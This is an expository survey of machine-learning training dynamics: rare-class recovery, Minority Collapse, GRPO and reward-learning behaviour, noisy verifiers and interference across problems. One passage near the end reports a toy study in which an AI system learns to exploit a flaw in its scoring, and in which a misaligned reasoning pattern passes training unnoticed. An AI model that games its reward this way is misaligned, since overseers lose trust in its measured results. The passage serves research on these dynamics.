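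The recovery is very slow. The training loss falls in proportion to 1/t, but the direction approaches its limit in proportion to 1/log t, so halving the remaining error in direction requires squaring the number of steps. In the worked example, the boundary lies at x = −b/w. It passes the training examples of class B, at −0.5, around step 315. It reaches −0.25 around step 1,400 and takes more than 50,000 steps to reach −0.125. A new B input with a weak feature can therefore stay on the wrong side of the boundary long after the training error reaches zero.

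In *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018) prove that, for the related exponential loss, increasing the step size as the gradients shrink improves the convergence rate from 1/log t to log t/√t. Soudry and colleagues point out that Adam may converge to a different direction, so their guarantee doesn't apply to it.

### Minority Collapse

These results assume that the weights can grow freely, but most training includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights. *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model* (Fang, He and colleagues, 2021) showed that when the size of the weights is limited, a network can end training unable to tell its rare classes apart.

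The layer-peeled model of Fang and colleagues keeps only the last layer of a network, which has one weight vector, or classifier, for each class. The layers below turn each input into a feature vector, and the logit for a class is the dot product of its classifier and the feature vector. Fang and colleagues assume that the lower layers can produce any features, so they treat the feature vector of each training example as a free variable. The only constraints are separate limits on the average squared lengths of the classifiers and the feature vectors. The best solution under these limits shows what a well-trained network should look like.

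When all classes are the same size, the solution has a pattern called neural collapse, which Papyan, Han and Donoho had already observed in real networks. All examples of a class have the same feature vector, which points in the same direction as the class's classifier. The K classifiers have equal lengths and are as far apart as possible, with a cosine of −1/(K − 1) between any two. The angle between two classifiers is 120 degrees with three classes and 96.4 degrees with ten.

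When some classes are common and others rare, the angles between the rare classes' classifier vectors shrink as the imbalance grows. The total length of the vectors is limited, and the model reduces the loss most by using it to separate the common classes. Fang and colleagues calculated that the angle between the rare classifiers reaches zero at a finite imbalance ratio, where these classifiers merge into a single vector. They call this Minority Collapse. The model then gives all the rare classes equal probability on any input.

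They had predicted this before seeing it in a network. They then trained VGG and ResNet image networks on CIFAR-10 and on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing pictures. For VGG on CIFAR-10, the rare classifiers merged at about the predicted ratio, and at a lower ratio when weight decay was stronger. The imbalance needed could be extreme. A ResNet with seven common classes and three rare ones collapsed fully on CIFAR-10 at 5,000 to 1, which left one image in each rare class.

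Under Minority Collapse, a model can't classify every training example correctly, because a tie between three rare classes can be broken correctly for at most one of them. But a collapsed network may still recognise that an input belongs to some rare class, so collapse alone doesn't mean that the model mistakes rare inputs for common ones.

*Optimal Representations for Generalized Contrastive Learning with Imbalanced Datasets* (2026) extends the result to contrastive learning, which trains a network by comparing pairs of examples. The paper proves that if one class is common enough and the rest are equally rare, all the rare classes end up with the same feature vector, pointing directly away from the common class.

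### How the penalty decides between recovery and lasting failure

Fang and colleagues proved that the rare classifiers merge in the limit of infinite imbalance and relied on numerical solutions for finite ratios. Hong and Ling (2023), in *Neural Collapse for Unconstrained Feature Model under Cross-entropy Loss with Imbalanced Data*, found the exact threshold for a closely related model, with penalties on the features and classifiers in place of fixed limits. Let λ be the geometric mean of the two penalty weights, N the total number of training examples and n_B the number in each rare class. The rare classes collapse if

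λ > √n_B / N.

When a model starts to distinguish two rare classes, it adds a new pattern to the table of logits for all N examples. As the pattern grows, the average loss falls at a rate of √n_B/N and the penalty rises at a rate of λ. These rates are the two sides of the inequality. If the penalty rises faster, the best solution leaves the two classes merged. Adding examples of common classes makes N larger, so each rare example counts for less in the average loss, but it doesn't reduce the penalty.

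With k_A common classes and k_B rare ones, the threshold for the ratio of their sizes is

r = (1/k_A) × (1/(λ√n_B) − k_B).

For five classes of each kind, 100 images in each rare class and a penalty of λ = 0.005, the formula gives a threshold ratio of 3 to 1. Hong and Ling trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10 with these settings, and the rare classes collapsed once the common ones had about 300 images each, as the formula predicts. With a penalty ten times weaker, the threshold rises to 39 to 1, and it goes to infinity as the penalty goes to zero.

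At an even stronger penalty, all the classes collapse. The logits then depend only on the output biases, as in the 90/10 example, and the model has total error on every rare class. Hong and Ling's formula for this second threshold was less accurate. The real network collapsed completely at somewhat weaker penalties than predicted.

*Neural Collapse for Cross-entropy Class-Imbalanced Learning with Unconstrained ReLU Features Model* (Dang, Tran and colleagues, 2024) derives an exact threshold for each class when the features can't be negative, as with ReLU activations. The result covers any mixture of class sizes and shows that a model can lose its rarest class while keeping one that is slightly more common.

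Collapse differs from the failure in the CTC theorem, where gradient descent settled in a bad region although a perfect solution existed elsewhere. Hong and Ling prove that their model has no bad local minima, so the collapsed solution is the best one available under the penalty, and longer training or a better starting point can't improve on it. The lower layers of a real network are not completely flexible, so this part of the theory may not carry over exactly.

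A large enough penalty makes the temporary failure in the 60 to 1 example permanent. With (λ/2)(b² + w²) added to the loss, the finished model classifies B inputs correctly if λ is below about 0.0026. Above that value, it gets all of them wrong however long it trains, because the penalty keeps w too small to outweigh b. With equal class sizes, the best solution is correct at any λ.

Whether a rare class recovers therefore depends on how far the model can raise its confidence. If the model has features that separate the classes and nothing limits the size of its weights, the gradient from common examples shrinks and the rare examples gain more influence over the updates. A strong penalty on the weights stops them from growing enough for this to happen. Ending training early can also prevent recovery. In the worked example, a model stopped at step 300 would have total error on B.

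### Reweighting, oversampling and test accuracy

Without a penalty on separable data, giving rare examples more weight or repeating them speeds up the recovery. It doesn't change the final direction of the weights, because the maximum-margin solution doesn't depend on how often an example is repeated. With a penalty, it does change the final solution. Fang and colleagues prove that in the layer-peeled model, repeating each rare example w times has the same effect as having w times as many rare examples, so repeating them by the full imbalance ratio makes all the angles equal again.

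Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Collapse on Imbalanced Datasets and Open-Set Scenario*, prove a similar result for a loss that averages within each class and then across classes. If all feature vectors and classifiers have a fixed length, this loss is lowest when they form the same evenly spaced pattern as with balanced data, even if a class has only one example. The result does not extend to classes with no examples. Li and colleagues show that the classifiers of all such classes coincide, because the data contain nothing that could separate them.

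A balanced arrangement of the training examples doesn't guarantee good results on new ones. Fang and colleagues trained networks on FashionMNIST with 6,000 images in each common class and six in each rare one. The table gives test accuracy on the rare classes alone. Its third column gives the score of a model that recognises every rare input as rare but guesses which rare class it belongs to.

| Network | Rare classes | Guessing among them | No oversampling | Best oversampling |
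|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11 | 7 | 14.3% | 15.3% | 41.1% |
| VGG11 | 5 | 20.0% | 20.3% | 57.2% |
| VGG11 | 3 | 33.3% | 17.0% | 30.5% |
| ResNet18 | 7 | 14.3% | 30.7% | 37.9% |
| ResNet18 | 5 | 20.0% | 34.3% | 53.5% |
| ResNet18 | 3 | 33.3% | 5.5% | 8.1% |

The low scores were partly due to having only six images to learn from, but the extra data on common classes also made the networks worse at the rare ones. When Fang and colleagues kept the same number of rare images and cut the common classes down to match, accuracy on the rare classes was higher.

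With three rare classes and no oversampling, both networks scored well below the guessing level, so they must have assigned many rare inputs to common classes. Merged rare classifiers can't explain that part of the error. It is closer to the early takeover in the worked example, but it was still present here after 350 passes through the data.

Oversampling helped in all six cases, though the reported gains are slightly inflated because Fang and colleagues chose the best of four rates by test accuracy. The best rate was never 1,000, which balances the classes exactly. Repeating six images a thousand times gives a class its full weight in the loss, but the network still trains on only six distinct images of that class.

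## Reward learning on one input: how sampling favours the answer already most likely

In reinforcement learning, a model has to produce an answer before it can learn whether the answer is good, so likely answers get more feedback than unlikely ones. A model that is nearly certain of a wrong answer may rarely try the right one. By contrast, a labelled example of a rare class produces a gradient even if the model would never have predicted that class.

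### The expected update

A policy gradient method samples an answer from the model, gives it a reward r, and raises the log-probability of that answer in proportion to the reward. REINFORCE, the simplest version, makes no further adjustment. For a single prompt with a separate logit for each possible answer, drawing answer y changes the logits by

Δz_j = λ r_y (1[y = j] − p_j),

where λ is the step size and the bracket 1[y = j] is 1 for the drawn answer and 0 for the others. The model draws each answer with probability p_y, so the average change is

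E[Δz_j] = λ p_j (r_j − r̄), where r̄ = Σ_y p_y r_y.

The difference between an answer's reward and the average reward is its advantage.

If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is P, the total probability of the right answers. The average update is λp_j(1 − P) for a right answer and −λp_jP for a wrong one. This is P times the update from the set likelihood loss, so on a single prompt with small steps, the two methods follow the same path at different speeds.

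In the earlier example, the acceptable answers A and B had probabilities of 0.25 and 0.05, and the unacceptable answer C had 0.70. One average policy gradient step of size 1 changes these to 0.325, 0.056 and 0.619. A goes from 5 to 5.75 times as likely as B, while the set likelihood loss made it eight times as likely. The most likely acceptable answer still ends up with most of the probability, but more slowly than under the set likelihood loss.

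The factor P matters most when the model is almost always wrong. The table shows roughly how many average steps of size 0.1 it takes to raise the right answer's probability to one half when there is one right answer and one wrong answer.

| Starting probability of the right answer | Cross-entropy | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 15 | 67 |
| 0.01 | 28 | 540 |
| 0.001 | 39 | 5,070 |

With accurate rewards, a small average step never lowers P, so on a single prompt, a wrong answer that starts out most likely should eventually lose its lead. Real training can still fail because it stops too early, because it relies on random samples, or because the rewards are inaccurate.

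### Constant rewards and a dispute over translation

Choshen and colleagues simulated the choice of a single token, starting from the output distributions of a trained translation model. The reward was 2 for the target token, 1 for the ten tokens that were most likely at the start, and 0 for all others. Within 100,000 steps, the target became the most likely token only if it had started in second place. If it started below fourth place, its probability barely rose even after a million steps. Meanwhile, all three measures of peakiness increased, mostly within the first few hundred steps.

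Small average updates don't fully explain this. Suppose the leader has a probability of 0.60, the target has 0.05, and other tokens with a reward of 1 have the remaining probability. The average reward is 1.05, so the target's logit rises on average and the leader's falls. At the simulation's learning rate of 0.1, average updates would put the target ahead in fewer than 320 steps. But every draw of the leader receives a positive reward and raises its logit, and these random increases can outweigh the small average change in the target's favour.

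In a second simulation, Choshen and colleagues isolated the effect of sampling by giving every token a reward of 1. Every advantage is then zero, and so is the average update. Yet when they took one step from each of 10,000 trained distributions, the average entropy fell from 2.9 to 2.85, and the top token's probability rose far more often than it fell.

For example, suppose a model starts with two equally likely answers. After one step of size 1, the answer it drew has a probability of 0.73. Each answer is equally likely to be drawn, so its average probability stays at 0.5, but the entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.58 whichever one is drawn. Once one answer reaches a probability of 0.99, drawing it again changes almost nothing, and the model draws the other only once in a hundred times. Over a long run, one answer or the other therefore has nearly all the probability most of the time.

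*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) compares this kind of sampling noise to genetic drift, where a gene variant with no advantage spreads through a small population by chance. Drawing more samples per update weakens the drift.

Choshen and colleagues also tried a constant reward on a full translation system. They measured quality with BLEU, which scores overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. Training with a real reward raised the score from 30.31 to 30.73, and a constant reward raised it to 30.72. They suspected that much of the reported benefit of reinforcement learning in translation came from peakier outputs and had little to do with the reward.

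Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, tested this by varying peakiness directly through the sampling temperature, which divides the logits before softmax. Temperatures above 1 give more varied samples. They also tried subtracting a baseline, the running average of past rewards, from each reward. The table shows results for a German–English model that they adapted to a new kind of text. Minimum risk training, in the last row, compares five samples for each sentence.

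| Training | Relative rise in top token's probability | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Before adaptation | – | 20.35 |
| Policy gradient | 89% | 22.62 |
| Temperature 1.2 | 79% | 21.58 |
| Temperature 0.8 | 95% | 23.82 |
| With a baseline | 95% | 24.53 |
| Constant reward | 115% | 20.35 |
| Minimum risk training | 104% | 27.08 |

The constant reward is evidence against the peakiness explanation, because it produced the largest rise in peakiness and no improvement in translation. Even with a learning rate ten times lower, it gained only 0.09 BLEU on average. The temperature results alone would fit the explanation, since lower temperatures gave both peakier outputs and better translations, but they are much weaker evidence.

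When reward learning used the kind of text the model had already been trained on, no method gained much more than half a point. Kiegeland and Kreutzer think a constant reward had looked as good as a real one because the model had little left to learn, so even a useful reward could improve it only slightly.

Subtracting a baseline, the same number for every reward, removes the drift. The average update stays the same, but a constant reward becomes zero and has no effect. A baseline also makes some rewards negative, so the model can learn to avoid poor answers that it draws often. In Kiegeland and Kreutzer's experiments, both a baseline and a higher temperature helped move target tokens up from the lowest ranks.

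### Right-or-wrong rewards in language models

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on problems where an automatic check can mark each answer right or wrong, such as mathematics and programming. A common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples a group of answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

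If one of eight answers is right, its advantage is 2.65 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.38. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. At a success rate of 0.001, this happens in 99.2% of groups of eight. Learning is fastest at intermediate success rates, and Rad and colleagues calculate that the best rate is one half.

They describe GRPO with replicator dynamics, a model of natural selection in which the share of type i changes at the rate

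dp_i/dt = p_i (f_i − f̄),

where f_i is its fitness and f̄ is the average fitness. For a policy gradient, fitness is proportional to p_i(r_i − r̄), so a right answer becomes fitter as it becomes more common. Among wrong answers the effect is reversed. The likeliest wrong answer loses most, and the wrong answers become more equal as they disappear. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives similar dynamics, with random sampling, for different answers that use the same strategy.

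Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, tested how right answers compete in a small model with three right answers. The answer that started with the highest probability ended up with most of the probability. When all three started equal, the winner was whichever one the early samples happened to favour. Once an answer's probability is far below 1/K, where K is the group size, most groups don't include it.

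Lochab and colleagues use this concentration on the most likely answer to explain why RLVR often raises pass@1 but lowers pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is right. On a single prompt, pass@k is 1 − (1 − P)^k, where P is the total probability of all right answers, so concentrating that probability on one right answer doesn't lower pass@k. The loss has to come from sampling noise, or from other problems where the favoured method fails and the alternatives would have worked.

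Their remedy shifts some of the update from common right answers to rarer ones in the same group, much as the uniform loss does for acceptable sets. It improved pass@64 by up to 10 percentage points on AIME24, a set of competition mathematics problems. It can only help right answers that the model samples, so it doesn't solve the problem of a very low success rate.

### When the check makes mistakes

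A faulty check can turn slow learning into learning the wrong answer. Suppose it accepts right answers at a true-positive rate TPR and wrong answers at a false-positive rate FPR. The average reward is then P × TPR + (1 − P) × FPR. Subtracting this from the expected reward for each kind of answer gives advantages of

(1 − P)J for right answers and −PJ for wrong ones, where J = TPR − FPR.

The errors therefore multiply the whole average update by J. If J is positive, the model still converges on right answers, but more slowly. If J is negative, training favours wrong answers instead, so the model converges on the most likely wrong answer and has total error on that prompt.

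Rad and colleagues tested this by adding random errors to the check while training a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python programs. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the test problems on the first attempt. The table shows its accuracy after two passes through about 10,000 training problems.

| J | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |
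| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |

The change of direction at J = 0 matches the theory closely. A check only slightly worse than chance destroyed nearly all of the model's ability. Rad and colleagues also predict that every positive J leads to the same final accuracy if training lasts long enough, but the runs were too short to test this.

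At the same J, accepting wrong answers did more harm than rejecting right ones. Dividing by the standard deviation probably explains part of this. At a success rate of 12.8%, the standard deviation is 0.44 if the check accepts 70% of wrong answers, but only 0.19 if it rejects 70% of right ones. Updates are therefore about 2.3 times as large in the second case.

### Which samples make a distribution peakier

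Individual samples can move probability in surprising ways. A language model builds its answer token by token, and in GRPO every token has the advantage of the whole answer. YSS, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization*, compare the probability of the drawn token with

C = Σ_i p_i²,

which is the chance that two independent draws give the same token. They call a token a peak if its probability is at least C, and a valley if it is lower. They then trained a model on mathematics problems using only one kind of update at a time.

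| Drawn token | Answer | Effect on entropy | Training on these updates alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak | Better than average | Usually lowers it | Stable, but soon stops improving |
| Valley | Better than average | Raises it | Collapses into increasingly random text |
| Peak | Worse than average | Usually raises it | Collapses into increasingly random text |
| Valley | Worse than average | Lowers it | Improves at first, then collapses into confident, repetitive text |

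The last row is an example of the squeezing effect, a term from Ren and Sutherland's work on learning dynamics. Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, and training penalises the fourth. A step of size 0.1 with an advantage of −1 lowers its probability to 0.088. The second and third tokens also fall slightly, to 0.197 and 0.098, while the first rises to 0.616. The penalty raises the logit of every other token in proportion to its probability, so the first token gains most.

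The most likely answer gains probability from such a penalty even if it is wrong. But if it is wrong, the model also samples it more often than any other wrong answer, and on average its own penalties outweigh these gains. The squeezing effect can therefore make a distribution peakier without making the wrong answer win in the long run.

In *SPS*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that squeezing limits how many new solutions a model finds. They trained a mathematics model on 3,000, 5,000 or 10,000 problems, and pass@128 on AIME25, a later set of competition problems, did not rise steadily in any of these runs. This fits their explanation but doesn't rule out others, such as updates on one problem affecting answers to another. Their remedy alternates GRPO with training on the model's own less likely answers. On another competition set, it raised a smaller model's pass@128 to 63.3%, 10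 percentage points higher than GRPO alone.

YSS and colleagues instead update the model only on answers that are better than average. In their tests, this matched or improved on GRPO and was often more stable. But with right-or-wrong rewards, its average update points in the same direction as the ordinary policy gradient. The method avoids penalizing unlikely tokens, but the right answer with the highest probability still becomes more likely relative to the others.

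### What a right-or-wrong reward leaves open

Like the set likelihood loss, the expected value of a right-or-wrong reward depends only on the total probability of the right answers. Dymetman (2026) points out in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that many different distributions therefore earn a perfect expected reward, and which one the model reaches depends on training.

A common way to settle the choice is to add a penalty for moving away from the original model. The penalty is a weight β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. Without limits on what the model can represent, the best distribution is proportional to

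a(y) exp(r(y)/β),

where a(y) is the original probability of answer y. As β approaches zero, this distribution approaches the original model with its wrong answers removed, which Dymetman calls the filtered model. In the example with A at 0.25 and B at 0.05, the filtered model gives them 0.83 and 0.17. Policy gradient without the penalty ends with nearly everything on A.

But a real model may be unable to represent the filtered distribution. Dymetman tested this with sequences of three tokens, where each token is 0, 1 or 2 and a sequence is right if its first and last tokens match. The trained model chose the third token from the second alone, without access to the first. The table shows what it learned as the penalty became weaker.

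| β | Entropy | Most likely sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.52 | 000: 37% |
| 0.2 | 1.10 | 000: 63%, 111: 20%, 222: 14% |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 000: 97% |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 000: 99.6% |

Dymetman attributes the collapse mainly to the model's limited memory. This explains why the model stopped producing sequences such as 010, but not why it ended up producing only 000. It could have produced 000, 111 and 222, all of which are right, by repeating its first token. Sharing the probability among them would also have kept it closer to the original model, so the penalty would have been smaller than for 000 alone. The final collapse must therefore come from training. Dymetman's own results support this, since a model that could represent the filtered distribution also collapsed when the penalty was weak.

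### When the starting policy decides the outcome

An early lead can remain an advantage even when rewards are unequal. In a toy model by the research group Geodesic (2026), an AI system can attempt a task faithfully, exploit a flaw in the scoring, or fail. The faithful method works on 80% of tasks, so it earns an average reward of 0.8, while the exploit always earns 1.

While the average reward is close to zero, the faithful method gains faster if it is more than 1.25 times as likely as the exploit. In Geodesic's simulations, the exploit won when both methods started out equally likely, but the model learned the faithful method first if the exploit started out rare enough. The exploit still has the higher reward, so average updates eventually favour it.

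That switch can be slow. If the faithful method starts with a probability of 0.999 and the exploit with 0.001, the exploit needs about 2,500 average steps of size 1 to reach a probability of one half. With small groups of samples, the outcome varies much more between runs. Some runs drew the exploit early and learned it, even from a starting point where average updates would have kept the faithful method ahead throughout the simulation.

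The starting point matters even more when two ways of producing the same behaviour get the same reward. Geodesic gave a model one aligned and one misaligned pattern of reasoning, which led to the same behaviour in training but different behaviour in new situations. Three runs with different starting mixtures of the two patterns had the same success rate throughout training. Only the run that started with more of the aligned pattern behaved well in the new situations.

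Geodesic presents these results as illustrations, not as evidence about real language models. Measurements from real training runs would be a better test. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for making them. It breaks down changes in a trait's frequency into the training pressures that cause them.

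## Reward learning on many inputs: how solved problems hold back unsolved ones

On a single prompt, an average policy gradient step with accurate rewards never lowers the model's success rate. This isn't guaranteed when a model trains on many prompts at once, because the prompts share parameters and a step that helps with one problem can hurt another. The average step also scales with the current success rate (the factor P in the single-prompt case), so problems the model already solves fairly often influence the shared parameters far more than problems it almost never solves.

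### Ray interference

Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019) describe in *Ray Interference* how two conditions together create winner-take-all regions, where the winner is a group of inputs rather than an output. In these regions, one part of the task improves while all the others stall or get worse. The first condition is negative interference, where progress on one part of the task undoes progress on another. The second is a link between performance and learning speed, which arises in reinforcement learning because the model generates its own training data.

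Their smallest example is a contextual bandit, a task in which the model sees a context, chooses one answer and receives a reward. There are two equally common contexts and two answers. Answer A is right in context 1 and B is right in context 2. Each context has its own weight, w_1 or w_2, and both share an output bias b that favours A. With σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)), the success rates are

J_1 = σ(w_1 + b) and J_2 = σ(w_2 − b).

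Let g_1 = J_1(1 − J_1) and g_2 = J_2(1 − J_2). An average policy gradient step moves w_1 by g_1, w_2 by g_2 and b by g_1 − g_2, all times the step size. The right answer's lead in context 1 therefore changes by 2g_1 − g_2, and the success rates change at the rates

dJ_1/dt = g_1(2g_1 − g_2),

dJ_2/dt = g_2(2g_2 − g_1).

Context 2 gets worse whenever g_1 is more than twice g_2. It improves only under the condition for rare classes, 1 + C cos α > 0, where C is now g_1/g_2 and cos α is −1/2. Unlike a rare class, the trailing context is at a disadvantage only because it starts with a lower success rate. If starting points are close to zero and equally likely in every direction, about 59% are in a winner-take-all region.

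Suppose J_1 starts at 0.10 and J_2 at 0.03. With steps of size 1, J_1 reaches 0.90 after about 14 steps, when J_2 has fallen to 0.005. J_2 falls to a minimum of about 0.0012 around step 250 and doesn't reach one half until around step 900. If both contexts had started at 0.065, the same total, both would have reached one half in about 20 steps.

The table shows how much each condition contributes, starting from 0.10 and 0.03 in every row.

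| Training | Steps until both success rates reach one half |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, shared bias | 4 |
| Expected reward, no shared bias | about 40 |
| Expected reward, shared bias | about 900 |

With cross-entropy, the gradients interfere at the same angle, but the interference can only lower the success rate of the context that is doing better. This is because the cross-entropy gradient lacks the factor J, so the context with the lower success rate has the larger gradient.

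### How long the plateaus last

The equations have only one stable end point, where the model solves both contexts, so the context that falls behind is eventually solved too. The point where the model solves one context and fails completely on the other is a saddle. Training can approach it closely before leaving, which produces a plateau in the learning curve, often a very long one.

In Schaul and colleagues' simulations, half the runs with a total starting success of 0.2 hit a plateau flat enough to make learning ten times slower than necessary. The plateaus vanished when each context had its own parameters. They also vanished when the training data came from random choices or from labels. Using deeper or wider networks made no qualitative difference.

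With eight contexts and eight answers, runs typically learned about three contexts before the first plateau and then learned the rest one at a time. Each plateau lasted exponentially longer than the one before. One likely reason is that success rates on the last contexts fall for the longest time, so they are far below their initial values when the model starts to learn those contexts. Another is that the model has to improve on each new context without disturbing what it has already learned, which leaves it fewer directions to move in.

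Low success rates slow real training more than they slow these average updates, because GRPO learns nothing from a group of samples with no right answer. At a success rate of 0.03, about 22% of groups of eight samples contain a right answer, but at 0.0012 only 1% do. A delay of 900 average steps can therefore last longer than the whole training run.

Schaul and colleagues point out that plateaus do not always occur in deep reinforcement learning, even on complex tasks. Progress on one part of a task can also help another, and common training techniques may reduce interference as a side effect. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether language models suffer from interference.

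### Interference among mathematics problems

In *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025) looked for the same effect in RLVR. They trained Qwen2.5-Math models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and a Llama model with 3 billion on about 40,000 mathematics problems. Each run lasted 500 steps of GRPO with eight samples per problem. They tested the models on the benchmarks AIME 2024, AIME 2025, Math500 and Minerva.

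For the smaller Qwen model, average pass@1 rose steadily, but pass@256 fell below that of the base model after about 300 steps and kept falling. The trained model answered more reliably on average but solved fewer problems when given 256 attempts.

To find out why, Nguyen and colleagues measured how an update on one problem affects another. If the model trains on answer y to problem x, the log-probability of answer y′ to problem x′ changes by approximately

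Δ log π(y′|x′) = ηKA,

where η is the step size, A is the advantage of y, and K is the dot product of the gradients of the two log-probabilities. If K is zero for every pair of different problems, they can't interfere. A positive K means that rewarding y also makes y′ more likely, and a negative K means that it makes y′ less likely.

Computing K for a language model takes a great deal of compute, so Nguyen and colleagues measured the left-hand side instead. Before training, they sampled four answers to each training problem from the base model, then tracked how each update changed the log-probabilities of these answers. The average squared change grew over time, so updates had increasingly strong effects outside their own batch. The average change for right answers fell, which they take as evidence of negative interference.

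That measurement mixes interference with another effect. If a problem has several right solutions and training favours one, the others lose probability even without interference from other problems. The results on the test problems are better evidence. The models never trained on those problems, so any loss must come through shared parameters. On all four benchmarks, pairs of checkpoints with more negative interference also had larger declines in pass@128.

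The problems that lost accuracy were mostly ones that the base model could solve but rarely did. On Math500, Nguyen and colleagues compared the 64 problems that gained the most accuracy with the 64 that lost the most. The base model already gave correct solutions high probability in the first group but low probability in the second. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) reports the same pattern in a study of 3,000 prompts. After GRPO training, the model stopped solving problems whose rare correct answers could be found in a large sample but were usually missed in a small training group. Keeping the model close to its original distribution on those problems preserved the rare answers.

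A habit learned on one set of problems can spread to another, as happened with Minerva. The Qwen models solve some problems by writing Python code and others by reasoning in words. Words worked better on the training problems, and training moved the models almost entirely to words. Code had worked better on Minerva before training, so the change removed a method that those problems needed. Reasoning in words came to dominate across inputs, much as a single output does in a classifier with a strong output bias.

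### Measuring the conflict directly

Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, measured gradients directly, though only for the final hidden layer. They compared 86 hard problems, which a distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama model solved less than 10% of the time, with 464 easy ones, which it solved more than 85% of the time. The easy problems' gradients tended to point along the average gradient, while the hard problems' gradients tended to point against it, so a step that raises average accuracy would tend to lower success on the hard problems.

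The conflict also works in the other direction. For a problem with success rate p, the gradient of pass@k is the gradient of pass@1 multiplied by

k(1 − p)^(k−1).

For k = 8, this weight is 5.6 at a success rate of 5% and less than one millionth at 90%, so training for pass@8 gives hard problems most of the influence. On any single problem, improving one objective also improves the other, so any conflict between them must come from combining problems.

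Barakat and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for pass@8 in five runs. Over 500 steps, pass@8 rose from 83.8% to 85.5% and pass@1 fell from 70.1% to 67.7%. The cosine between the two average gradients went from slightly positive to −0.25. Reweighting can thus protect the hard problems, but it does some harm to performance on the easy ones.

### Why the usual safeguards miss it

GRPO normally includes clipping, which removes the incentive to change a sampled token's probability by more than about 20% in one round of updates. Clipping applies only to answers in the current batch. In Nguyen and colleagues' runs, the share of tokens outside the 20% range stayed stable within the batch but grew steadily on the answers they had set aside.

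Many systems also penalise the KL divergence of the trained model from the base model. Nguyen and colleagues argue that this can't prevent the loss either, because the usual form, reverse KL, barely penalises forgetting. Suppose the base model gives one solution a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, and training changes these to 0.999 and 0.001. Reverse KL is then 0.10, and it never exceeds 0.11 even if the second solution disappears. Forward KL, which averages over the base model's answers instead of the trained model's, is 0.37 and grows without limit as the second solution's probability approaches zero. The argument is sound in theory, but their GRPO runs used no KL penalty, so they didn't test it.

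The paper's own method, SELF, trains only on problems that the model gets wrong under greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at each step. It also adds a small forward KL penalty, implemented as ordinary training on the base model's answers. The table shows the results on Minerva, in percent.

| Model | Measure | Base | GRPO | SELF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | pass@1 | 16.8 | 24.0 | 23.1 |
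| | pass@256 | 70.7 | 65.1 | 68.8 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | pass@1 | 11.6 | 29.4 | 30.4 |
| | pass@256 | 66.9 | 60.7 | 71.7 |
| Llama, 3 billion | pass@1 | 8.3 | 15.8 | 17.0 |
| | pass@256 | 49.3 | 50.7 | 57.4 |

Across the three models and four benchmarks, GRPO scored below the base model in ten of twelve cases at the largest number of attempts. SELF beat GRPO in all twelve and the base model in nine, and its pass@1 was never much more than two points below GRPO's. SELF changes both the choice of problems and the penalty, so these scores don't separate their effects.

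### Evidence that training can widen what a model solves

A model can learn to solve new problems even while its pass@256 declines. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) followed individual problems while training the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model for 20 passes through a mathematics dataset. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, mostly early in training. More problems became unsolvable later, so the total number of solvable problems fell.

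Most of the benefit came early too. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, average pass@1 on two benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 dropped from 75.2% to 70.6%. Stopping at the fifth pass would have avoided much of the loss in pass@256 with almost no reduction in pass@1.

Chen and colleagues call this overtraining. If one of eight sampled answers is right, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and at that rate the model is practically certain to solve the problem in 256 attempts. Further updates on the problem can't improve its pass@256 but can still hurt performance on other problems. The estimate is rough, since a model with a true success rate of 0.001 on a problem will occasionally get one of eight samples right, even though its pass@256 on that problem is only 23%.

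They then updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts were wrong. GRPO subtracts the average reward across the attempts, which would have left no learning signal on these problems, so they skipped that step and gave each wrong answer a reward of −1. This raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Updating only on problems with more successes tended to lower pass@256, and the drop grew with the success rate.

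Overtraining on solved problems explains the losses only if it interferes with other problems, since concentrating probability on one right answer doesn't lower pass@k for the same problem. The extra updates are wasted on solved problems, and they harm unsolved ones because the problems share parameters.

Chen and colleagues' full method weights each problem by how much it could still add to pass@k. On AIME 2025 it reached a pass@256 of 63.3%, against 53.3% for the base model and 46.7% for GRPO. AIME has only 30 problems, so it solved three more than the base model. On the larger OlympiadBench, the method matched the base model's 78.5%, but its pass@1 was 2.5 points below GRPO's.

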